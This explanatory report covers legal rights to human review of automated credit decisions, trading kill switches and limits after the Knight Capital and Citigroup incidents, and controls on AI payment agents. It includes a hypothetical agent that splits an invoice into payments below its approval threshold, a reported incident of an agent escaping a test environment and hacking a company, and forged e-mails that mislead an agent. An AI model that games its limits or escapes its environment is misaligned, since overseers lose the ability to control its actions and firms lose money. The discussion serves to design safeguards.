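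The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. A nurse who learns that the gap in pay made the difference knows to send the employment contract, which would not be clear from "Your application did not meet our criteria." MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reported that a company that considers the information a trade secret must notify an authority or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right, rather than just withhold it.

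Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for giving several applicants too little information when they asked why it had refused them credit cards. The company's system had automatically refused their applications although their credit records were good. The authority announced the fine in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and made great efforts to improve its process.

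The authority wrote in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, that the company's replies were so general that applicants couldn't follow the decisions. In its view, people can use their right to human review only once they know which factors decided their own case. The company and the authority then worked out wording for refusals that applicants could understand and that still protected the company's legitimate secrets. This weakens the common objection that a lender can't explain its refusals clearly without giving away such secrets. The fine was for inadequate explanations, though, and the authority did not find that the company had denied anyone a human review or that any of the applicants should have got a card.

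Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. If a firm bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if an officer made the decision with the system's help, so it helps people whom Article 22 doesn't cover. But it doesn't include a right to a review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

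It is less clear when Article 86 starts to matter for lenders. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act set new dates for a related duty to tell people that a firm is using a high-risk system on them, as Digital Policy Alert recorded when negotiators reached their deal in May. The amendments don't seem to have changed the date of Article 86, which was due to apply from August 2026. But the article depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until then. Even if the lender won, it would gain little, because consumer credit law now requires much the same explanation.

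### A wider right for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), avoids the dispute over "solely". Under its Article 18, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, as almost every lender's does. If an officer refuses an applicant after glancing at a score, the applicant may have no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR but can still ask for a review under the Directive.

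The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. After a refusal, the lender must tell the consumer without delay that the assessment was automated, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. This duty may matter as much as the right itself, since few people know they can ask for a human assessment.

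The Directive binds lenders through national laws, which countries had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). It covers most consumer loans and credit cards, but not mortgages or loans above €100,000. A mortgage applicant rejected by an automated system must therefore rely on Article 22 or other laws.

Two other parts of Article 18 affect what a reviewer can do. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy alone. Once the lender has signed an agreement, it can't cancel on the grounds that it assessed the consumer wrongly, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. If the reviewer approves the nurse's loan and later decides that the gap in pay should have counted for more, the bank can't cancel the loan, but it can if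 the contract turns out to be a forgery. Because a reviewer can correct a mistaken refusal later but not a mistaken approval, some reviewers may be more cautious than they should be.

### Attempts to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22. The new text would have stated when automated decisions are allowed and clarified that a firm could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Businesses welcomed the proposal, but the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

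The change has not passed. National governments removed it from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Talks will begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Commission's wording could still return during those talks.

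### The UK's weaker prohibition

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A bank no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to refuse a loan automatically, unless it uses specially protected data such as health records. It must still tell customers about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

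Little has changed for UK customers who complain, because they still have the right to reach a person. The main loss is for those who don't complain. Under the EU's prohibition, an authority can act against a bank that unlawfully automates its refusals, even if no customer objects. The UK's new approach, which its data protection regulator describes as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by Inside Privacy), relies on someone making the challenge.

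Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but firms must consider how far they relied on profiling. The regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its interpretation in draft guidance on 31 March 2026, including *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). It became the Information Commission on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In a commentary for employers, Chambers explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

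If a lender's system sends out a refusal and an officer reviews the file a week later because the nurse asked, the lender has provided a safeguard, but the original refusal was still solely automated. If the officer properly reviews the file before the refusal goes out, the decision is human and the safeguards don't apply. A UK customer therefore has a legal right to human review only if no person was meaningfully involved in the original decision. Customers without that right can still use the bank's complaints process and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

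In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) referred to evidence that firms apply the standard of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator expected to issue the final guidance in the summer of 2026, while a code of practice that courts must take into account is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Both apply to any firm that handles personal data, including banks.

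### California's test for a reviewer

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more exactly. Under rules it completed in September 2025, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a firm's reviewers fall short on any of these requirements, the firm is using automated decision-making technology, even if it describes the process differently in its procedures. Firms already using these systems must comply by 1 January 2027.

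Such a firm must notify people before it uses the technology for a significant decision, explain the logic on request and let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the information the person submits, so a bank couldn't ignore the nurse's contract and run the same data again.

The rules list lending among the significant decisions, but the California law behind them exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That Act covers the data people provide to get a loan for personal or household purposes. The nurse's application would therefore fall outside California's rules, and the nurse would have to rely on the federal right to reasons for a refusal. A baker borrowing to buy an oven for the shop might be better protected,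 because the Act doesn't cover business loans.

### One refused application, from request to complaint

Suppose the nurse lives in an EU country that has put the Directive into national law, and applies online to borrow €15,000. The bank's system estimates a 9% probability of default and refuses within seconds. In the refusal letter, the bank tells the nurse that the assessment was automated and that there is a right to a human one. The nurse asks for an explanation and a review, and the bank replies that the main reason was the three months without pay. The nurse then sends the bank the contract.

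A reviewer now reads the file, calls the hospital and confirms that the nurse's post is permanent and pays €2,900 a month after tax. After €1,100 for rent, €900 for existing debts and about €300 for the new loan, the nurse would have about €600 a month left to live on. The bank's policy requires €800, so the reviewer refuses the loan and tells the nurse why.

The nurse has received everything the law promises but still has no loan. In the preamble to the Directive, the European Union (2023) stated that a review should not necessarily lead to credit, and that the lender may refuse even after a positive assessment. The review did replace the machine's incorrect reason for refusing with a correct one, which the nurse can act on by paying off a debt or asking for a smaller loan.

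Another reviewer might have spent two minutes on the file, left the contract unopened and reached the same refusal. The nurse could tell the two reviews apart only by the bank's reply. If the bank writes that it accepts the new salary and sets out the remaining €600, someone has read the contract, but nobody may have read it if the bank writes only that it has carefully reconsidered the application and stands by its decision. Even a genuine review is hard to verify, because reviewers who rarely disagree with a system may be careful or merely deferential.

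If the reply is empty, the nurse can complain to the data protection authority. An applicant in Berlin did this after a bank automatically refused him a credit card. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. The Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit (2023), the city's data protection commissioner, concluded that he couldn't meaningfully contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. The commissioner fined the bank €300,000, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. An authority can also order a bank to explain a decision or review it properly, and a court can award compensation for harm, but neither would normally order the bank to lend.

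The bank should record these reviews separately from overrides that its own staff start. If it refuses 1,000 people, 50 ask for a review and reviewers reverse 20 of the refusals, the bank can't assume that 40% of the other 950 refusals were wrong too, since people with strong new evidence are more likely to ask. But if most of the 20 people had recently started a permanent job, the bank can search the other 950 for people in the same position and contact them.

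Complaints are slow. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later without deciding whether the scoring had been lawful. A customer who needs a car loan to start work next month can't wait that long, so they depend on the bank's first review.

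## Stopping trading algorithms and AI agents

A refused borrower can ask a person to review the decision, and a later approval repairs most of the harm, but trading and payments often leave no time for such a review. In August 2012, a faulty system at Knight Capital, a US broker, made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Reviewing each trade for ten seconds would have taken one person more than 460 days without a break.

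When a system is this fast, people have to make most of their decisions before it starts. They set limits that software enforces on every order or payment, choose when the system must wait for approval, and keep the power to stop it. Trading firms have decades of experience with such controls, including some expensive failures. The systems that failed at Knight and later at Citigroup were conventional trading software, but the problems caused by their speed also apply to AI agents.

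### Limits before a trade and a kill switch after it

In the US, the main rule on these limits is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule of November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed set price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The controls must also be designed to block orders that would push the total for a customer, or for the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold. Without a limit on the total, 10,000 orders of $50,000 each could all pass a limit of $100,000 per order and add up to $500 million.

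The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the broker, with limited exceptions, to have direct and exclusive control of these checks. A hedge fund that trades through the broker therefore can't loosen the limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts during trading, and controls on the resulting market and credit risks. Article 12 also requires a kill switch with which a firm can, in an emergency, immediately cancel a single unexecuted order or all of them on every venue. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. Article 12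 has applied since January 2018, and UK law has the same wording in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

A kill switch can cancel only unexecuted orders. If an algorithm has mistakenly offered a million shares and buyers have already taken 300,000, the firm can cancel the other 700,000 but has still sold 300,000. Only a check before the order goes out can prevent those sales.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

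Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August.

The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. The 2012 update was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order setting, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

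A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have blocked almost none of the orders.

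From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

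Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. It was reasonable to suspect that code, since it had gone live that morning. But without it, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight now had the fault.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. Assuming for simplicity that the loss built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid a $12 million penalty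 in the first case brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight's staff were right to intervene, but they tried to repair the fault, which required understanding it, when they could have simply disconnected the router. Their mistake is therefore a poor argument against human intervention in general. One of Knight's trading groups also already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight hadn't given the router a similar control.

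### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup, a person dismissed correct warnings from the software. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

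The trader then checked the one figure on the screen that was wrong. The index price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and showed the basket's value as -58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. Some of the warnings could be overridden, and the trader overrode them without scrolling down rather than cancel everything. The next box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

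Of the 711 warnings, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority. A trader can override a soft block but not a hard one. The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion |
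| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Never suspended, and still available to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, while the warnings that relied on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. Citigroup was also lucky to have chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day to match the market's usual volume. This was meant to get a fair price, but it also left time to cancel, and Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm.

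The people assigned to watch for such errors didn't stop this one. Because of staff leave, the usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them, though it noticed that European markets were falling and searched the newswires for a cause. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team e-mailed its concerns 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

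The trader found the error at 09:07, when a separate risk system showed a position of minus $800 million instead of the expected plus $1.075 billion. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, and the last orders stopped at 09:10. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

### Which blocks a person may override

Soft blocks suit unusual orders that a trader may have a good reason to place, such as those exceeding 30% of a stock's average daily trading, which triggered a soft warning in Citigroup's system. Orders that nobody on the desk should ever need to place call for a hard block. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by the time of the incident the limit was $4 billion. That was about 69 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than 1% of what the trader entered, so the same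 block in London would have cancelled the whole basket without getting in the way of ordinary trades. Citigroup introduced it there 11 days after the incident.

Citigroup's London operation had a hard block that stopped any order above $2 billion for a single stock in a basket. The remaining 291 orders passed because each was within the limit. They averaged less than $700 million but totaled $196 billion. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million.

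A hard block can allow exceptions, provided that someone other than the person who placed the order decides on them. Under Article 15 of the EU regulation, a firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This takes the decision away from a trader who may be in a hurry and may have made the mistake that triggered the block.

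Firms also need to control changes to the limits. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile, Citigroup raised that limit to 15%. The change may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident, in which the higher limit allowed sales that the old one would have stopped. A temporary change should have an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the change.

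### Controls on AI agents

Unlike a trading algorithm, which follows steps that people wrote, an AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so a firm can't list in advance everything it might do. The FSB's June draft warned that the resulting risks could "materialise at great speed" and that staff might not notice or be able to intervene quickly, according to Allwork.Space's *Global regulators push banks to treat AI agents more like synthetic employees* (2026).

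If a firm follows the FSB draft and has one or two people approve an agent's larger payments, a second approval helps only if the second person checks the payment independently. Two people who each miss one bad payment in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if the second approves whatever the first approved.

The draft also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems. An agent can read an invoice, match it to an order and prepare the payment, but a person has to send it. This is safer than telling an agent with full access not to pay without permission, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions still can't use access it doesn't have. The draft applies the same principle, called least privilege, to an agent's other permissions and to any sub-agents it uses. However, involving a person in every payment removes much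 of the saving, so many firms will probably let agents send small, routine payments themselves.

A firm needs logs to tell which payments to recall, though logs don't prevent bad payments. The draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier, which serves the same purpose as the EU's rule on tracing orders to algorithms. It also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the final result, including what the agent counted as success. Since an AI's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, investigators should give more weight to the record of what it did. Logs can also give early warning, for example by showing that an invoice agent has gone beyond its task and started to query customers' medical records, even if all its payments so far have been correct.

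In October, the FSB added risk-based approval triggers and dropped the idea of synthetic employees, citing feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in agents, CNA reported. Policymakers had also become more worried that AI could get around safeguards, partly because an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Both changes make sense for payment limits. Suppose a clerk can make payments of up to £10,000 without approval and has time for 40 a day. The clerk can pay out at most £400,000 by mistake in a day. An agent with the same limit that makes one payment a second could pay out that much in 40 seconds. The clerk's slowness was part of the control, so the same limit is a much weaker control on a faster agent.

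The OCC points banks to automatic limits, which could restore some of that protection, for example by capping what an agent can pay out in an hour. Under MAS's proposed guidelines, firms would keep controls on an agent for as long as they use it.

### A payment to a new account

An insurer uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent can pay up to £10,000 by itself. Larger payments need one person's approval, or two people's if they exceed £50,000. At 16:10 on a Friday, the agent receives an e-mail in the name of a roofing firm that the insurer has used for three years. The e-mail contains new bank details and an invoice for £9,400, which matches a real repair. The agent prepares an instant transfer. Once it goes through, the insurer can't cancel it and can only ask the receiving bank to return whatever is left.

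A limit based on value alone would let this payment through, so the insurer has added a trigger for any account it hasn't paid before. The payment system holds the transfer and sends a reviewer the e-mail and the old and new bank details. The reviewer calls the roofing firm on the number in its original contract, since a fraudster could have put a false number in the e-mail. The firm says it hasn't changed banks. The reviewer rejects the transfer, which is an override, and sends the £9,400 to the old account.

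If nobody at the roofing firm had answered, the payment should have waited until Monday. A supplier would then have received its money three days late, which is a smaller harm than losing £9,400 to a thief. But waiting can sometimes be riskier. If a bank owes cash to a clearing house by five o'clock, missing the deadline could put it in default, so the bank needs a second reviewer on call for such payments.

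The example suggests approval rules that depend on more than the amount:

| Payment | Known account? | Reversible? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9,400 to a supplier | No | No | Hold until a person confirms the account |
| £9,400 to a supplier | Yes | No | Agent pays |
| £60,000 between the insurer's own accounts | Yes | Yes | Agent pays, and staff check the day's transfers |
| £60,000 to settle a claim | Yes | No | Two people approve |

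Firms can also make some payments easier to reverse. If the insurer holds every first payment to a new account for 24 hours, anyone who spots a problem during that time can cancel it. The delay works like the slow pace of Citigroup's algorithm, except that the insurer has chosen it to allow time for cancellation.

### Split payments and too many requests

Suppose the next invoice is for £27,000. The agent's instructions are to pay invoices promptly, and it has learned that payments above £10,000 wait for approval. It might send three payments of £9,000. It may simply treat instalments as a faster way to do its job, without any intent to deceive. The FSB warned of this kind of problem in its final text, which said that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

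The remedy is to limit totals as well as single payments, as the US market access rule does for orders. The insurer could require approval once an agent's total payments on one invoice, or to one supplier within a week, exceed £10,000. It also needs a combined cap for all its agents, since 20 agents that can each pay out £100,000 a day can together pay out £2 million. The payment system should enforce these limits, and the agents should be unable to change them.

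Limits on totals will also catch legitimate payments, such as those to a roofer who did four small jobs in a week. If a firm adds a trigger for every possible problem, its reviewers may get so many requests that they approve them all without reading. Citigroup's pop-up had this fault, with 711 warnings that were mostly about single stocks in the basket. One line showing the basket's total value would have been much more useful to the trader. The soft block designed to show that total went off, but because of the missing price feed, it showed only that the system couldn't find the value.

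Citigroup had a similar problem four years earlier. In May 2018 a client asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase, split the order and bought 2 million shares, but they didn't see the alert for the sale until the market had closed. The price had jumped, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The PRA found that the monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, or show which orders were linked.

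A firm that uses payment agents can learn from both incidents. Its reviewers should see the largest irreversible payments first, and three payments on the same invoice should appear as one request. If reviewers have approved every request from a trigger for a year, the firm should check a sample of those payments before it removes the trigger, because automation bias may have led reviewers to approve bad ones.

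### AI that monitors AI

Some agents do too much for people to follow, even with good triggers. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans for agents that can run by themselves for hours, but said longer-running agents weren't yet secure enough for corporate use. The FSB accepts in its draft that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI. In one version, which it calls "AI-in-the-loop", AI raises alerts and people respond. The firm and its staff remain accountable even when AI does most of the monitoring.

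An AI monitor can greatly reduce reviewers' work. Suppose an insurer's agents make 20,000 payments a day, of which ten are wrong. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, reviewers get about 209 alerts instead of 20,000 payments. But they won't see the tenth wrong payment, and because only about one alert in 23 is for a wrong payment, they will get used to dismissing alerts.

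The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If both use the same underlying model and read the same forged e-mail, both may well treat it as genuine. The Asian Banker reported an FSB warning that reliance on shared models could make institutions behave alike, and the same can happen within one firm. A monitor that compares the bank details with a supplier list the agent can't edit is more independent. This comparison doesn't need AI, and the wording of an e-mail can't change its result.

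An alert is useful only if it leads to action. At Citigroup, 284 alerts appeared on a screen but did not stop anything. A monitor should therefore be able to pause a payment by itself, or pause the agent if it detects several suspicious payments in a row. A person can then decide whether to resume. A mistaken pause usually causes only a delay. The monitor shouldn't be able to release payments or raise limits, because a mistake there could lose money permanently.

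### The hour after a stop

Suppose the insurer had no trigger for new accounts. At 16:30 an employee finds that forged e-mails have led the agent to change the bank details of 12 suppliers since lunch, and that it has already paid five of them. The employee stops the agent.

The insurer has to make sure that the agent has really stopped. Disabling its login may leave payments queued at the bank, or a sub-agent running with its own access. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's consultation, proposed that firms set a target for how long it takes to fully deactivate an agent after deciding to stop it, and test whether they meet it. This is a good idea because firms could learn from a test, rather than in an emergency, whether a stop takes several attempts, as it did at Citigroup. Staff should also leave the agent's code and instructions alone for now. Knight's staff made their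 loss worse by trying to repair a system that was still running, and changes could also destroy evidence of what went wrong.

Staff then try to recover the money. They use the log to list the five payments and call the receiving banks, starting with the largest and most recent, because thieves often move stolen money on within minutes. They also compare the supplier list with the previous night's copy, in case the agent made changes that nobody has noticed.

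While the agent is off, other suppliers still expect their money, so two employees make payments by hand. If 140 payments are waiting and 15 are due that day, they pay those 15, using the bank details from the previous night's list, and leave the rest until Monday. They must mark each invoice as paid in the agent's records, or the agent may pay it again after a restart. This works only if employees still know the process and have access to the bank account. A firm can check this by switching the agent off for a morning every few months and having staff make the payments.

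Stopping a trading algorithm doesn't remove the positions it has built up. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its router stopped. Even an algorithm that is working correctly can leave a firm exposed if someone stops it halfway. For example, if it has bought $50 million of shares but hasn't yet sold the futures meant to offset them, the firm will lose $1 million if the market falls by 2%. Someone on duty needs the authority to complete or unwind such trades by hand, within their own limit.

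Before restarting the agent, the insurer should check whether any of its other agents can change a supplier's bank details based on an e-mail. Ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise. It fixed that desk's system, but the SEC found that it hadn't considered whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The insurer could easily make the same mistake by only blocking the forger's e-mail address before switching the agent back on.

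## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Few people would object to stopping a router that is losing $10 million a minute, but it is much harder to tell whether a loan officer who overrules a credit model makes better decisions than the model would alone. The officer can improve on the model only by having relevant information that the model lacks and weighing it correctly. In field experiments, some lenders gained from letting staff adjust a model's recommendations, mainly for borrowers with little public information. But another lender made more money on the loans that software handled without its underwriters.

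### When an override pays

Suppose the nurse's bank earns £600 on a £15,000 loan that the borrower repays and loses £9,400 on one that defaults. If six of 100 borrowers default, the bank earns £56,400 from the other 94 and loses £56,400 on the six. It breaks even at that rate, so it lends only up to a 6% probability of default. If nine default, as the model predicts for applicants like the nurse, the bank loses £30,000. The officer's approval is worthwhile only if the contract brings the nurse's risk below 6%. If four of 100 people with such contracts default, the bank earns £20,000 by approving them all.

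On these figures, an officer who approves applicants the model would refuse has to be right at least 94% of the time for the bank to avoid a loss, while one who refuses applicants the model would approve can be wrong far more often. If ten of 100 such applicants would have defaulted, refusing them all saves the bank £40,000 but denies loans to 90 people who would have repaid. Whether an override improves a decision can therefore depend on whether one measures the bank's profit or people's access to credit.

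Extra knowledge doesn't help an officer who misjudges its importance. For instance, an officer might learn that an applicant once closed a failing shop and worry about it too much. People also misjudge probabilities. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes a hypothetical loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. By the same formula, the manager would treat a 3% risk of default as if it were 15% and turn away a good customer without learning anything new.

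### Why ordinary loan records mislead

A bank can't tell whether overrides improve decisions just by comparing the cases its staff decided with those its model decided, because the staff's cases aren't a random sample. Suppose a model decides the easiest 90% of applications and refers the hardest 10% to officers. If the model is wrong in 5% of its cases and the officers in 15% of theirs, the officers may still be better, since the model might have been wrong in 25% of the hard cases. Comparing only loans with the same score helps, but officers also react to things that no score captures, such as evasive answers, which may predict repayment whatever the officer decides.

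Refused applicants have no repayment records, so a study of approved loans can't show whether officers were too strict.

Researchers can solve the first problem by randomly choosing which lenders or applications get human judgement. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so researchers can compare all the results instead of only the overridden cases. A lender can solve the second problem by approving every applicant for a while, as a few large lenders and an Asian micro-lender with loans averaging about $450 have done. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used the micro-lender's repayment records from that period to estimate what would have happened to loans that its staff refused at other times.

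### Experiments in which discretion helped

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, while the others still saw a fixed limit.

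Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other suppliers' customers. Because the slider was assigned at random, this difference is good evidence that discretion helped.

The improvement came mainly in decisions about private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies and private ones that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. This fits the idea that an override helps when the person has information the model lacks. A supplier who talks to a small customer every week may hear that a big order is coming, but if the customer announces the order online, the model may already have that information.

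The experiment lasted only a few months and measured late payment, which is much less serious than a loss. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The working paper found that discretion led to worse payment among customers for whom many suppliers competed. But suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted late payers to win business. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), confirmed the overall improvement but described the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets. The finding about competition is therefore less settled than the one about obscure borrowers.

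In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The evaluators got either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. Joint decisions were better than those made by the evaluators or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain varied among the four set-ups.

Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. Evaluators were best at correcting them when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate, but not much more frequent. Together, evaluators and the algorithm refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more people who later defaulted.

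Overriding a model too often can make decisions worse. Suppose a model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 loan applications. A loan officer who overrides the 50 most doubtful outputs, and is right about 30 of them, corrects 30 mistakes and adds 20, which reduces the total to 70. If the officer instead overrides 200 outputs and is right about 50, the total rises to 180, because 150 correct decisions have been reversed.

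### Mixed results at a Chinese lender

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who overrode a machine-learning model at a small-business lender in China. The lender had let AI make all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought people back. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

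Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers lent more than the model recommended, for longer and at lower interest rates. These changes raised profit by an estimated average of 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans, sometimes by a lot.

The officers' written notes help to explain the difference. Changes added more profit when the notes recorded that the borrower's family would help with repayment, or explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. An officer can learn such things in an interview, and they are hard to find in a database. Other circumstances went with worse results:

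| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Notes record family support | +0.5 percentage points |
| Notes are long | +0.4 points |
| Loan approved in the busiest hours | -0.2 points |
| Officer behind colleagues in number of approvals | -0.7 points |
| Officer and borrower from the same hometown | -1.0 points |
| Borrower also owes money to other lenders | -1.5 points |

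The hometown result suggests a risk in relying on personal knowledge, since an officer from the borrower's town may know more about the borrower but may also want to do them a favour. Referrals from existing clients or acquaintances, by contrast, were associated with slightly better results. The last row probably reflects the model's advantage when there is a lot of financial data to combine. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a sign that officers trusted their own judgement too much in such cases.

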